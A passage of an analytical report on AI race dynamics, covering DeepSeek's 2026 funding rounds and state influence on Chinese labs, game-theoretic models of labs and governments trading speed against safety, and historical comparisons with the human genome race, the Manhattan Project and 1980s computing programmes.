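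At its offer price, Zhipu was worth less than $7 billion. By mid-June, Jiang reports, the market valued it at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion. The contrast between American capital markets and Chinese state money is therefore incomplete, because private investors in China also pay high prices for companies that say they are pursuing AGI, as the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu both do.

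### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Until 2026, the hedge fund High-Flyer supplied all of DeepSeek's money from its profits, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies. He led DeepSeek's first outside funding round himself, although there had been speculation that a state fund for the chip industry would lead it. The other main investors were Tencent, the battery maker CATL, with about 5 billion yuan, and the internet companies JD.com and NetEase, with about 3 billion yuan each.

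Ordinary investors in DeepSeek accepted unusually weak terms. They got no votes or board seats and agreed not to sell for five years, according to *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business website 虎嗅网. The analysis draws on press reports, and DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms when it was published in late July.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion) |
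| Largest investors | Liang, 20 billion yuan; Tencent, 10 billion | Tencent and CATL, about 10 billion yuan each |
| State investors' share | About 2% | About 27% |
| Reported valuation | 330–400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| National AI fund's stake after the round | 0.28% | 0.39% |

Reports of DeepSeek's June valuation vary, but company records show two purchases that each imply a figure of roughly 350 billion yuan. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), ordinary investors paid about 30 billion yuan through a partnership that owned about 8.52% of the company, and the national AI fund paid about 980 million yuan for its 0.28%.

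郑 and 虎嗅网 both report that the national AI fund was the only investor to get voting rights in June. This is probably right, though company records don't prove it. The records list the fund as a direct shareholder, and under Chinese company law direct shareholders normally vote in proportion to their capital unless the company's articles provide otherwise. 虎嗅网 also reports that Liang has 100% of the votes, which can't be strictly true if the fund has any. It describes the fund's vote as tied to compute, which 郑 does not mention.

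The vote is too small to decide anything. A shareholder in a Chinese company generally needs 10% of the votes to call a special meeting and more than a third to block a change to the articles of association. A direct stake may be more useful as a source of information, since shareholders have a legal right to see minutes and financial reports.

The state's role grew in the second round. Registration records list 31 investors in a second partnership. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities, a state-backed broker, have shares of around 7.7% each. That works out at about 8 billion yuan each, roughly eight times what the national AI fund invested in June.

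The fund also bought more shares in the autumn, but it is missing from lists of the 31 because it again invested directly. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) gives the new capital registered to each buyer. If the fund paid the same price as the partnership, it spent about 980 million yuan. Adding that to the partnership's share of about 104.5 billion yuan gives 105.5 billion, which matches the reported total. So the fund may also have increased its votes.

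Selling these stakes has reduced Liang's share of DeepSeek's future profits, but he has given up very little control. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that his economic interest fell from about 84% after the June round to 67% after the October one. He still owns 99% of the company that manages both investor partnerships.

DeepSeek's funding came in the reverse of the order that Beraja and colleagues found. Liang and private companies supplied nearly all the money in June, and most of the state money arrived four months later, when the company was worth much more. State-owned companies may have had ordinary business reasons to invest. China Mobile and China Telecom, for example, sell cloud services and could benefit from close ties to a popular lab.

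The October round also valued DeepSeek at a high price relative to its revenue. China Daily, citing The Information, reports that the company's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by September. The round valued it at about 92 times that figure, compared with about 22 times for Anthropic at its offer price. State investors may be more patient than private ones, but in this round they were also betting on future growth.

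### Does "state-directed" describe these labs?

People who reject the label can point to Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 records of generative AI models filed in the government's registry up to November 2025. The records cover models that companies had trained, adapted or simply put into use, as well as the algorithms behind particular public services. Qian concludes that private companies, rather than the state, drive development, and that frontier developers are pursuing specialised models instead of all scaling up large language models. But she also finds that local governments influence where companies cluster by competing to offer them money.

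The registry is good evidence about who offers AI to the Chinese public, but much weaker evidence about military systems or models for internal use, which companies and agencies don't have to file. It also can't show where most of the compute went, because a minor adaptation of someone else's model counts as one record, the same as a frontier model. Nor does a filing by a private company rule out state involvement, since the company can have built the model with subsidies for a state customer.

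DeepSeek's treatment of state money in its second funding round also suggests that the state does not closely direct the company. According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, DeepSeek vetted its investors and rejected at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms were generally told that the terms were not negotiable. At least one state funder stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through the deal's structure.

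It is also unclear where the state would steer AI. An article in American Affairs argues that the central government has not settled on one approach and is letting several proceed, including scaling language models, building robots and spreading existing tools through industry. Whether Beijing is aiming for AGI is disputed. Liang, by contrast, made intelligence his company's goal before it took any state investment.

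The Chinese state does not need shares to redirect a private company. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 the government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. The owners of these companies had far more votes than the government did, but that did not prevent it from intervening.

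Asking a lab to do something is a better test of the state's influence than ordering it to stop, because stopping a business is easier than directing one. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on them. After persistent technical problems, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek took an expensive official request seriously when the state had no known stake in the company. The authorities apparently did not insist after the attempt failed.

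The leading Chinese labs mostly chose their own goals, found private money to pursue them and kept control when state investors arrived. In that sense, calling them "state-directed" is misleading, especially as an explanation of why DeepSeek wants to build AGI. The label better describes the limits within which the labs work and the spread of AI through factories and government offices. The US government can also restrict its labs, as its chip rules show, but an American company can challenge it in independent courts. Chinese companies have much less protection, so they have more reason to guess what officials want and do it before they are ordered to. Such influence would leave few traces in shareholder registers or model filings.

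A stock market listing would give the state another source of influence over DeepSeek. The company has reportedly hired Citic Securities, whose investment arm is one of its new backers, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites market reports that DeepSeek plans to file a prospectus at the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. The exchange would have to review the application, and the national securities regulator would have to register the offering. If DeepSeek comes to need public investors' money for its next generation of models, officials could slow the company down by delaying either step.

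## What race models predict for companies and for governments

Evidence from two countries can't easily isolate the effect of finance on a race. Formal models offer another way to study it, by leaving out almost everything else. They predict how rivals acting in their own interest would choose between speed and caution. Few of them have a variable for public or private money, so in most of them finance can affect the race only through another variable, such as how much a decision-maker stands to lose.

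### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

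A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better if it alone changed its safety level.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is enmity. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by the size of the cut in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with µ,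 because precautions seldom decide the winner when teams differ greatly in capability.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

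More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

Information about capabilities is also dangerous in this model, because a leader that knows a rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is always safest. Public knowledge is usually worse than private knowledge, but it can be better when both enmity and µ are low.

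### More rivals and more spending

Another standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, leaves out disasters and predicts how much rivals spend to win. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If every rival spends x, an extra dollar raises a rival's chance by (n − 1)/(n²x). Rivals stop spending more when an extra dollar adds exactly a dollar to their expected prize, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

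With a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 together, and each expects a profit of 25. Five rivals spend 16 each, or 80 together, and each expects a profit of 4. Adding competitors reduces each one's spending but raises the total as a share of the prize.

In recent models of AI races, more rivals bring more danger, but each rival does not always do less. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. More capital for labs could therefore speed up AI development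 without raising the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers, where a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each puts in 50%, and the chance is 75%. With four or five, each puts in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%.

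Each lab races harder here partly because Gan assumes that additional labs don't add to the total danger at a given speed, so each lab's share of the danger shrinks. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates. The comparisons are more informative than the levels, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set up the model so that three labs would choose 50%.

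### A worked example of delay

Suppose a lab or government with one rival can either race or delay. Delaying cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 40%, but if it does win, its risk of causing a disaster is 2% instead of 10%. The rival's disaster risk stays at 10%. These numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | If it races | If it delays |
|---|---|---|
| It wins safely | 45% | 39.2% |
| The rival wins safely | 45% | 54% |
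| Either of them causes a disaster | 10% | 6.8% |

Suppose a firm gains 100 from a safe win and can lose only 50 in a disaster. The expected value of racing is 45 − 5 = 40, and that of delaying is 39.2 − 3.4 = 35.8, so the firm races. For a state that gains the same prize but would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the expected value is −55 from racing and −28.8 from delaying, so it delays. Delaying becomes the better choice when the loss from a disaster exceeds about 181.

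The calculation so far assumes that neither the firm nor the state minds if its rival wins safely. If the state does mind, delay becomes less attractive, because it raises the chance of that outcome by nine percentage points. The state preferred delay by 26.2, so it will race if it counts a rival's safe victory as a loss of more than about 291. It may then accept more danger than it would if it didn't fear its rival, even though it bears twenty times as much of the harm as the firm does.

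A decision-maker's behavior depends on how much of the harm it would bear and how much it fears its rival. Ownership matters to the extent that it changes these, and it can raise or lower them. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, so it would share in Anthropic's success and has less reason to fear it. An official who would be blamed for losing a race but would have retired by the time of a disaster may behave more like the firm than the state.

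Some experimental evidence supports the role of fear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Laboratory participants don't face real disasters, so the experiment is better evidence about competitive instincts than about how governments would behave.

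### How much of the harm a company bears

Most of the harm from an AI disaster would be an externality, meaning it would fall on people other than the decision-maker. Courts can make a company pay for harm to others, but only up to the value of its assets and insurance. Limited liability also protects shareholders, who normally can't lose more than they invested. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay for the damage it might do. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists being judgment-proof as one reason companies take too little care, along with competition and the hope of a government bailout.

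A company with more assets has more to lose. If the firm in the worked example could lose 200 instead of 50, it would delay. A successful share sale could therefore make a lab more cautious, although it could also pay for a larger and more dangerous model. The cap on losses matters most for disasters that cost more than the company is worth but leave its owners alive, because in a catastrophe that killed everyone, the owners would lose far more than their shares.

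Gan separates a lab's failure to count harm to its competitors from its desire to beat them. If the three labs acted together, they would delay another month if doing so cut cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.0025. A racing lab would require a cut of about 0.083, 33 times as much, and competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that. This split depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Competition explains, on average, 65% of the difference in risk between racing and acting together when the probability of catastrophe is 75%, but 44% when it is 25%.

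### Would a larger disaster restrain governments?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

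They reject this account, partly because it leaves out the danger of racing. If that danger lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below 3, each government does best to hold back if the other does. Each still does best to race if the other races, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find four possible outcomes when two states choose whether to race or pause:

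- Both states pause because catastrophe would cost so much.
- Both race because they fear the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Either mutual racing or a mutual pause is stable, depending on trust.
- The leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

A mutual pause is easier to sustain when a catastrophe would be worse or winning would bring a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps sustain a pause, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

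*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players decide whether to deploy AGI first, and a disaster would hurt both equally whoever caused it. The expected loss from a disaster is therefore the same for leading and following, and cancels out when a player compares the two. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, each player loses 1,000 in a disaster and the follower gets no part of the prize. A player will deploy first for any prize above about 11, even though deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above about 122. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the second threshold to about 233 but doesn't change the first.

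The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about whether one player's restraint makes a disaster less likely. Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing makes a state's own development completely safe, while in Tan's model waiting only lets the rival go first, at the same risk. In the worked example, the state delays because doing so cuts the total chance of disaster from 10% to 6.8%. If the state's own development still carried a 10% risk after a delay, the total would stay at 10%, the loss of 1,000 would not affect the choice, and the state would race.

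Whether the race has already begun may also matter. Tan notes that in a model from RAND, an American research organisation, restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI (AI with the wrong goals) exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model covers governments deciding whether to start racing, while Tan's covers a race already under way. Tan suggests restoring caution either by imposing an extra penalty on the player that causes a disaster or by giving the loser a share of the prize.

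A player that considers itself safer than its rival has another reason to race, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of success, so the people who worry most about disaster may be the most eager to build AGI first. Similarly, if the state in the worked example thinks the rival's disaster risk is above about 36% instead of 10%, it races even if it doesn't mind the rival winning safely. Both sides can reason this way, but at least one must be wrong about being the safer developer.

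### Companies racing inside a race between states

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow itself but not its rivals, and that the same is true of countries. These two races interact because a government can stop its own companies from racing each other but can't give the same order to companies abroad.

In the worked example, suppose that two firms split the home country's 50% chance of winning equally. One of them delays, and its chance falls from 25% to 15%. The firm counts all ten points as a loss, but eight go to the other home firm and only two go abroad. With the same disaster risks and losses as before, the firm still races, while the government would prefer it to delay unless the government counted a foreign victory as a loss of more than about 633. If both firms delayed and the country's chance of winning fell to 40%, that threshold would return to 291.

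A company's fear of losing to a domestic competitor is a poor guide to how much its country would lose if the company slowed down. But foreign competition does constrain a government that wants to slow its whole industry, especially if foreign labs are close behind.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that is six months ahead of a follower, which initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge spreading out of the leader's labs. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. The leader can therefore delay for a while without losing its lead, but the timing of the delay also matters. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance if the follower keeps racing, because the ceiling mostly slows the leader late in the race, when a follower that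 catches up will have very capable systems of its own.

A mutual pause would avoid that problem, but each government could gain by secretly breaking it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the time a cheating follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The other side then has less time to respond and needs more monitoring to deter cheating. For about 19 months in Gan's example, both governments gain enough from the pause to justify that monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months.

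### Finish lines, shared prizes and the cost of safety

Many of these models assume a single finish line. That assumption fits a race to build an AI that gives its owner permanent military dominance, but not competition between companies that release a better product every few months. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that an AI arms race has no finish line short of conquest, and that leaked knowledge can help followers catch up when the leader accelerates.

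Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms in a race that never ends. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. When the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises.

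Two firms that start level can't sustain joint restraint if the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β). They can if it is above (1 − g)α, and permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, either joint restraint or permanent racing is possible. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Firms that care only about profit can therefore be cautious if they have enough future profit to protect. When the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, patient firms are also easier to restrain than impatient ones. Finance plausibly matters here, because an owner who can wait for returns might accept a slower race than one who needs to sell soon.

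Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can conceal its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. Real labs can react, so openness about capabilities seems more likely to help than the older model suggests, provided that the rivals prefer restraint to racing.

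The predictions also depend on the assumption that the winner takes everything. In Gan's model of competing labs, a lab with a year's lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If a lead counts for half as much, labs cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Commercial AI looks more like a shared market than a single prize, since customers can switch. Governments may still fear a decisive military advantage, so the winner-takes-all assumption probably describes their fears better than it describes the chatbot market.

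Being first can also be a disadvantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms release AI too early. It can also make them wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments without running its own.

Finally, safety work doesn't always slow a lab down. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and made chatbots much more useful, so a lab that skipped it would have fallen behind. Business customers may also pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask. But some safety work, such as holding back a finished model for months of testing, has an obvious commercial cost, and companies have less reason to do it voluntarily.

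Even compulsory safety work may reduce risk less than expected. In Gan's model, when all three labs have to raise their safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, they also raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the labs also chose their speed together.

Slowing down does not guarantee safety either. In Gan's model, if nobody learns anything useful during a delay, slower development has no benefit and prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. Even if the state in the worked example did not fear its rival's victory, it should delay only if doing so cuts its own disaster risk from 10% to below about 8%.

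## Earlier technology races between public programmes and private firms

Past technology races show how a few rivals actually behaved, which formal models cannot, though the conditions never quite matched those of AGI development. The closest comparison is the race to sequence the human genome, in which a public programme and an investor-funded company pursued the same goal. The Manhattan Project and the computing programmes of the 1980s are less useful for judging the effects of private money, but they show how governments behave when they fear a rival.

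### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to determine the order of the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. The US government was its largest funder, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, supported the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. In May 1998 Perkin-Elmer, an American maker of laboratory instruments, announced a plan to do most of the work in three years through a new company led by the geneticist Craig Venter (Perkin-Elmer, 1998). Perkin-Elmer would own about 80% of the company, which became Celera. Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998) put the budget at $300 million.

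US federal genome funding came to about $3.7 billion from 1990 to 2003, according to yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*. This is about twelve times the figure for Celera, but it covered much more than human sequencing. Only a small part paid for that, and the rest went to work on mice and flies, new technology, disease research and ethics. Celera also started eight years later, with faster machines, and planned to use collections of DNA fragments that the public project had produced.

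Machines could read only a few hundred letters at a time, so both sides broke DNA into fragments and used computers to fit the overlaps together. The public project first divided the genome into pieces of about 170,000 letters whose positions it knew, then broke up and reassembled each piece. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once. This saved mapping work but made it easier to misplace repeated passages.

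The public project changed its timetable twice within a year of Celera's launch.

| | Draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Target before Celera | No separate draft planned | 2005 |
| Target in autumn 1998 | 2001 | 2003 |
| Target in March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| Result | Announced June 2000, published February 2001 | April 2003 |

Sources disagree about how much Celera sped up the public Human Genome Project. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, a scholarly review, notes that the project had sequenced less than 15% of the genome in 11 years before competition sped it up. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2010) reports that many observers also credited competition. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plan Highlights* instead credited better technology, experience from pilot projects and foreign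 partners.

Officials had reason not to credit a competitor, but some of them had wanted to go faster before Celera existed. In his memoir *The Common Thread*, Sanger Centre director Sulston (2002) recalls urging the Wellcome Trust in December 1994 to cover most of the genome by 2001. The trust was considering another such request when the news about Celera broke. Within days it promised more money and raised the centre's target from one-sixth of the genome to one-third, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*.

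The federal genome budget grew by 37% in the three years to 1998 and by 30% in the three years after, so competition did not produce a surge in American public spending. The public project instead changed how it used the money. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a 2018 history of the project's data-sharing rules, it concentrated sequencing in five centres, adopted the same new machines as Celera and prioritised a rough draft over a finished sequence. Perkin-Elmer's instrument business made those machines, so it could profit from both sides.

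Competition is the most plausible reason the public laboratories published a draft first, because waiting for a finished sequence would have let Celera claim victory. It explains less well why the finished sequence arrived two years early, since the new machines would have made the laboratories faster anyway.

Celera could also have slowed the public work by giving Congress a reason to stop funding it. In June 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on whether the company had made the federal programme redundant. Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, argued that Celera's shareholders might later decide against giving data away. Both efforts continued. Celera had promised to release data every quarter, but Sulston reports that it quietly dropped the promise once the public project began its own draft. The public project's free data had made Celera's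 data harder to sell.

### Did Celera win with public data?

Venter had projected that Celera would read each stretch of DNA about ten times. The company stopped at about five and added the public project's data, which anyone could download within 24 hours. Celera said this saved about $60 million, a fifth of the original budget, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*.

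Waterston, Lander and Sulston argue in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that Celera's paper did not contain an independent sequence, because Celera had fed its software fragments of the public sequence along with its own random fragments. Celera had cut the public sequence into evenly spaced fragments, each overlapping the next by half, which preserved most of the information about how they fitted together. When Waterston and colleagues cut a finished chromosome in the same way, software rebuilt it with half the sequence in pieces of at least 421,000 letters. With more than twice as much random data, the figure was 11,000.

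All three were leaders of the public project, and they accepted that Celera's method might still work. *Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004) reports that Celera scientists published an assessment of their sequence in 2004, which Venter hoped would end what he called "all this whining". The public side later used whole-genome fragments for much of its mouse sequence, so Celera's bet on the method was reasonable. But Celera's speed is poor evidence of what private money could have done alone.

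### The March 2000 fall in biotechnology shares

Celera sold $855 million of shares in late February 2000 after planning to raise $300 million, according to the trade journalist Randall Osborne. On 14 March, the *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) called for raw human genome data to be freely available. According to Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*, Celera's shares fell 19% that day and those of Incyte, another genomics company, fell 27%.

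The statement did not change any law. Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, told reporters that it was "not about patents" (White House, *Press Briefing by Dr. Neal Lane*, 2000). BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) attributes the selling to mistaken reports that the US patent office had decided against patents on genes.

Biotechnology shares were also already vulnerable to a fall. *Wall Street and the commercial exploitation of the human genome* (Gaglioti, 2000), an article on a socialist website, reports that the Nasdaq biotechnology index dropped 12.5% that day, but had risen 81% in two months and had been declining since 6 March. One analyst told CNNmoney (2000) that investors had been taking profits and worrying that some valuations were unsustainable.

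Celera kept sequencing, because it already had its investors' money. In April it announced that it had sequenced one person's genome, and its shares rose by almost 22%. Politicians' statements can change a technology company's share price, but they slow its work only if it soon needs to raise more money.

Celera's longer-term problem was that its main product had a free substitute. Its parent company Perkin-Elmer, by then renamed Applera, described Celera's move into drug discovery and diagnostic tests (Applera, 2001). Investors had paid for faster science but captured little of its value. By September 2002, outside investors' shares in Celera were worth about $638 million, less than the company had raised in that single offering (Applera, 2002).

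### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera published its draft in 2001 but kept control over genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but companies needed a licence for commercial use. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, although they knew that the same data would be free by 2003.

Williams studied the 1,682 genes that Celera controlled, about 6% of the total. By 2009 they averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals used 3% of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests, against 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap could be because the public project had picked the most medically promising genes. So Williams also tracked each gene after Celera's control ended, and compared genes that became free in 2002 with those that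 became free in 2003. The results suggest that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

That estimate takes Celera's existence as given, so it does not settle whether the company did more harm than good. The harm can be roughly estimated from Williams's data, which are consistent with each extra year of restrictions setting knowledge about a gene back by a year. Public laboratories ended the restrictions on 1,047 of Celera's genes after about one year and on 635 after about two, a loss of roughly 2,300 gene-years. They also sequenced at least 12,000 other genes in 2001 or later. If competition brought that work forward by a little over two months on average, the gain would cancel the loss.

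This treats every gene as equally valuable, and they certainly are not. Still, an acceleration of two months seems likely, and Celera's entry probably helped research overall. Williams suggests that paying a lump sum for the data might have kept the speed without the restrictions.

Public funding did not guarantee openness either. The German research ministry gave a group of drug and chemical companies three months' privileged access to publicly funded data, until pressure from American and British scientists ended this for human sequencing. *The Bermuda Triangle* also finds that press accounts exaggerated the difference between Celera and the public project over patents, since American laboratories in the project obtained many patents themselves. The project's data were open because its main funders chose to enforce a rule requiring it, which Chinese funders also had to accept when China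 joined in 1999.

The comparison with AGI is weakest on risk. An error in a DNA sequence could waste a researcher's time, but no one feared that finishing first would endanger the public. The US agencies set aside 3–5% of their genome budgets for ethical, legal and social questions, but that work is hard to compare with testing a dangerous system. AGI developers also have no agreed target, whereas the genome was a fixed one that others could check. Even so, Sulston admits that both sides of the genome race stretched the meaning of "complete" to announce their drafts in June 2000.

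### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The Manhattan Project had no investors, so investor influence cannot explain anything it did. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion. More than four-fifths went on the Oak Ridge and Hanford sites, which produced material for the bombs, and about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed them.

The original reason for haste was fear of a German bomb, but German officials had concluded in 1942 that they could not build one in time to affect the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had achieved. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof, and by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945 he had it. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

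Japan had become a target well before the discovery in Strasbourg. Groves's superiors discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet in May 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill also named Japan in a secret memorandum in September 1944. The money spent added to the pressure to continue, since governments can find it as hard as investors to abandon an expensive project. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation.

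The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. He later recalled that scientific curiosity was the most common reason colleagues gave for staying. He also remembered Groves saying that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, so the Soviet Union was already replacing Germany as the rival.

The Manhattan Project took some dangers seriously. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe and others calculated that it would not. A fuller report in August 1946, a year after the first explosions, reached the same conclusion but still recommended further work. DuPont's engineers insisted on spare capacity in the Hanford reactors, which allowed operators to get the first one running again after an unforeseen by-product of the reaction shut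 it down. DuPont took a fee of one dollar and had the government cover its losses, so the company's caution did not come from fear of being sued.

The Manhattan Project put speed and secrecy ahead of caution. In December 1942 its scientists started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground without asking the university's president. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wanted the July 1945 bomb test done before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. It went ahead in unsettled weather, although the project's chief forecaster had preferred later dates. Nobody warned nearby residents, and radioactive fallout landed on their homes and ranches. The government let a small group judge the danger in secret, even though it would have suffered politically from a disaster.

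The atomic bomb was much easier to organise than a "Manhattan Project" for AGI would be. By 1942 physicists knew roughly what the bomb had to do and how they might make it. The government was the only customer, and wartime powers let it take land, scarce materials and skilled workers. AGI has no comparable specification, and private companies already own most of the relevant chips and employ most of the experts. The closer parallel is the risk of overestimating a rival. The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb, although their fear was reasonable given what they knew in 1942. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about a Chinese sprint to superintelligence raise the possibility of a similar mistake today.

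### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million. Large electronics companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent researchers to a central institute, but they kept their main businesses separate. The programme relied on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and on specialised machines with many processors.

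Japan's announcement alarmed other governments long before its plan produced any results. Britain launched its Alvey programme in 1983, with £200 million of public money and £150 million from industry. American companies formed a joint research venture in Texas, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust penalties for such ventures. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started Strategic Computing in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA's managers already wanted a larger computing programme, and the Japanese plan gave them a persuasive argument in Congress. A state plan can therefore prompt a rival plan partly because officials elsewhere find it useful in arguing for their own programmes.

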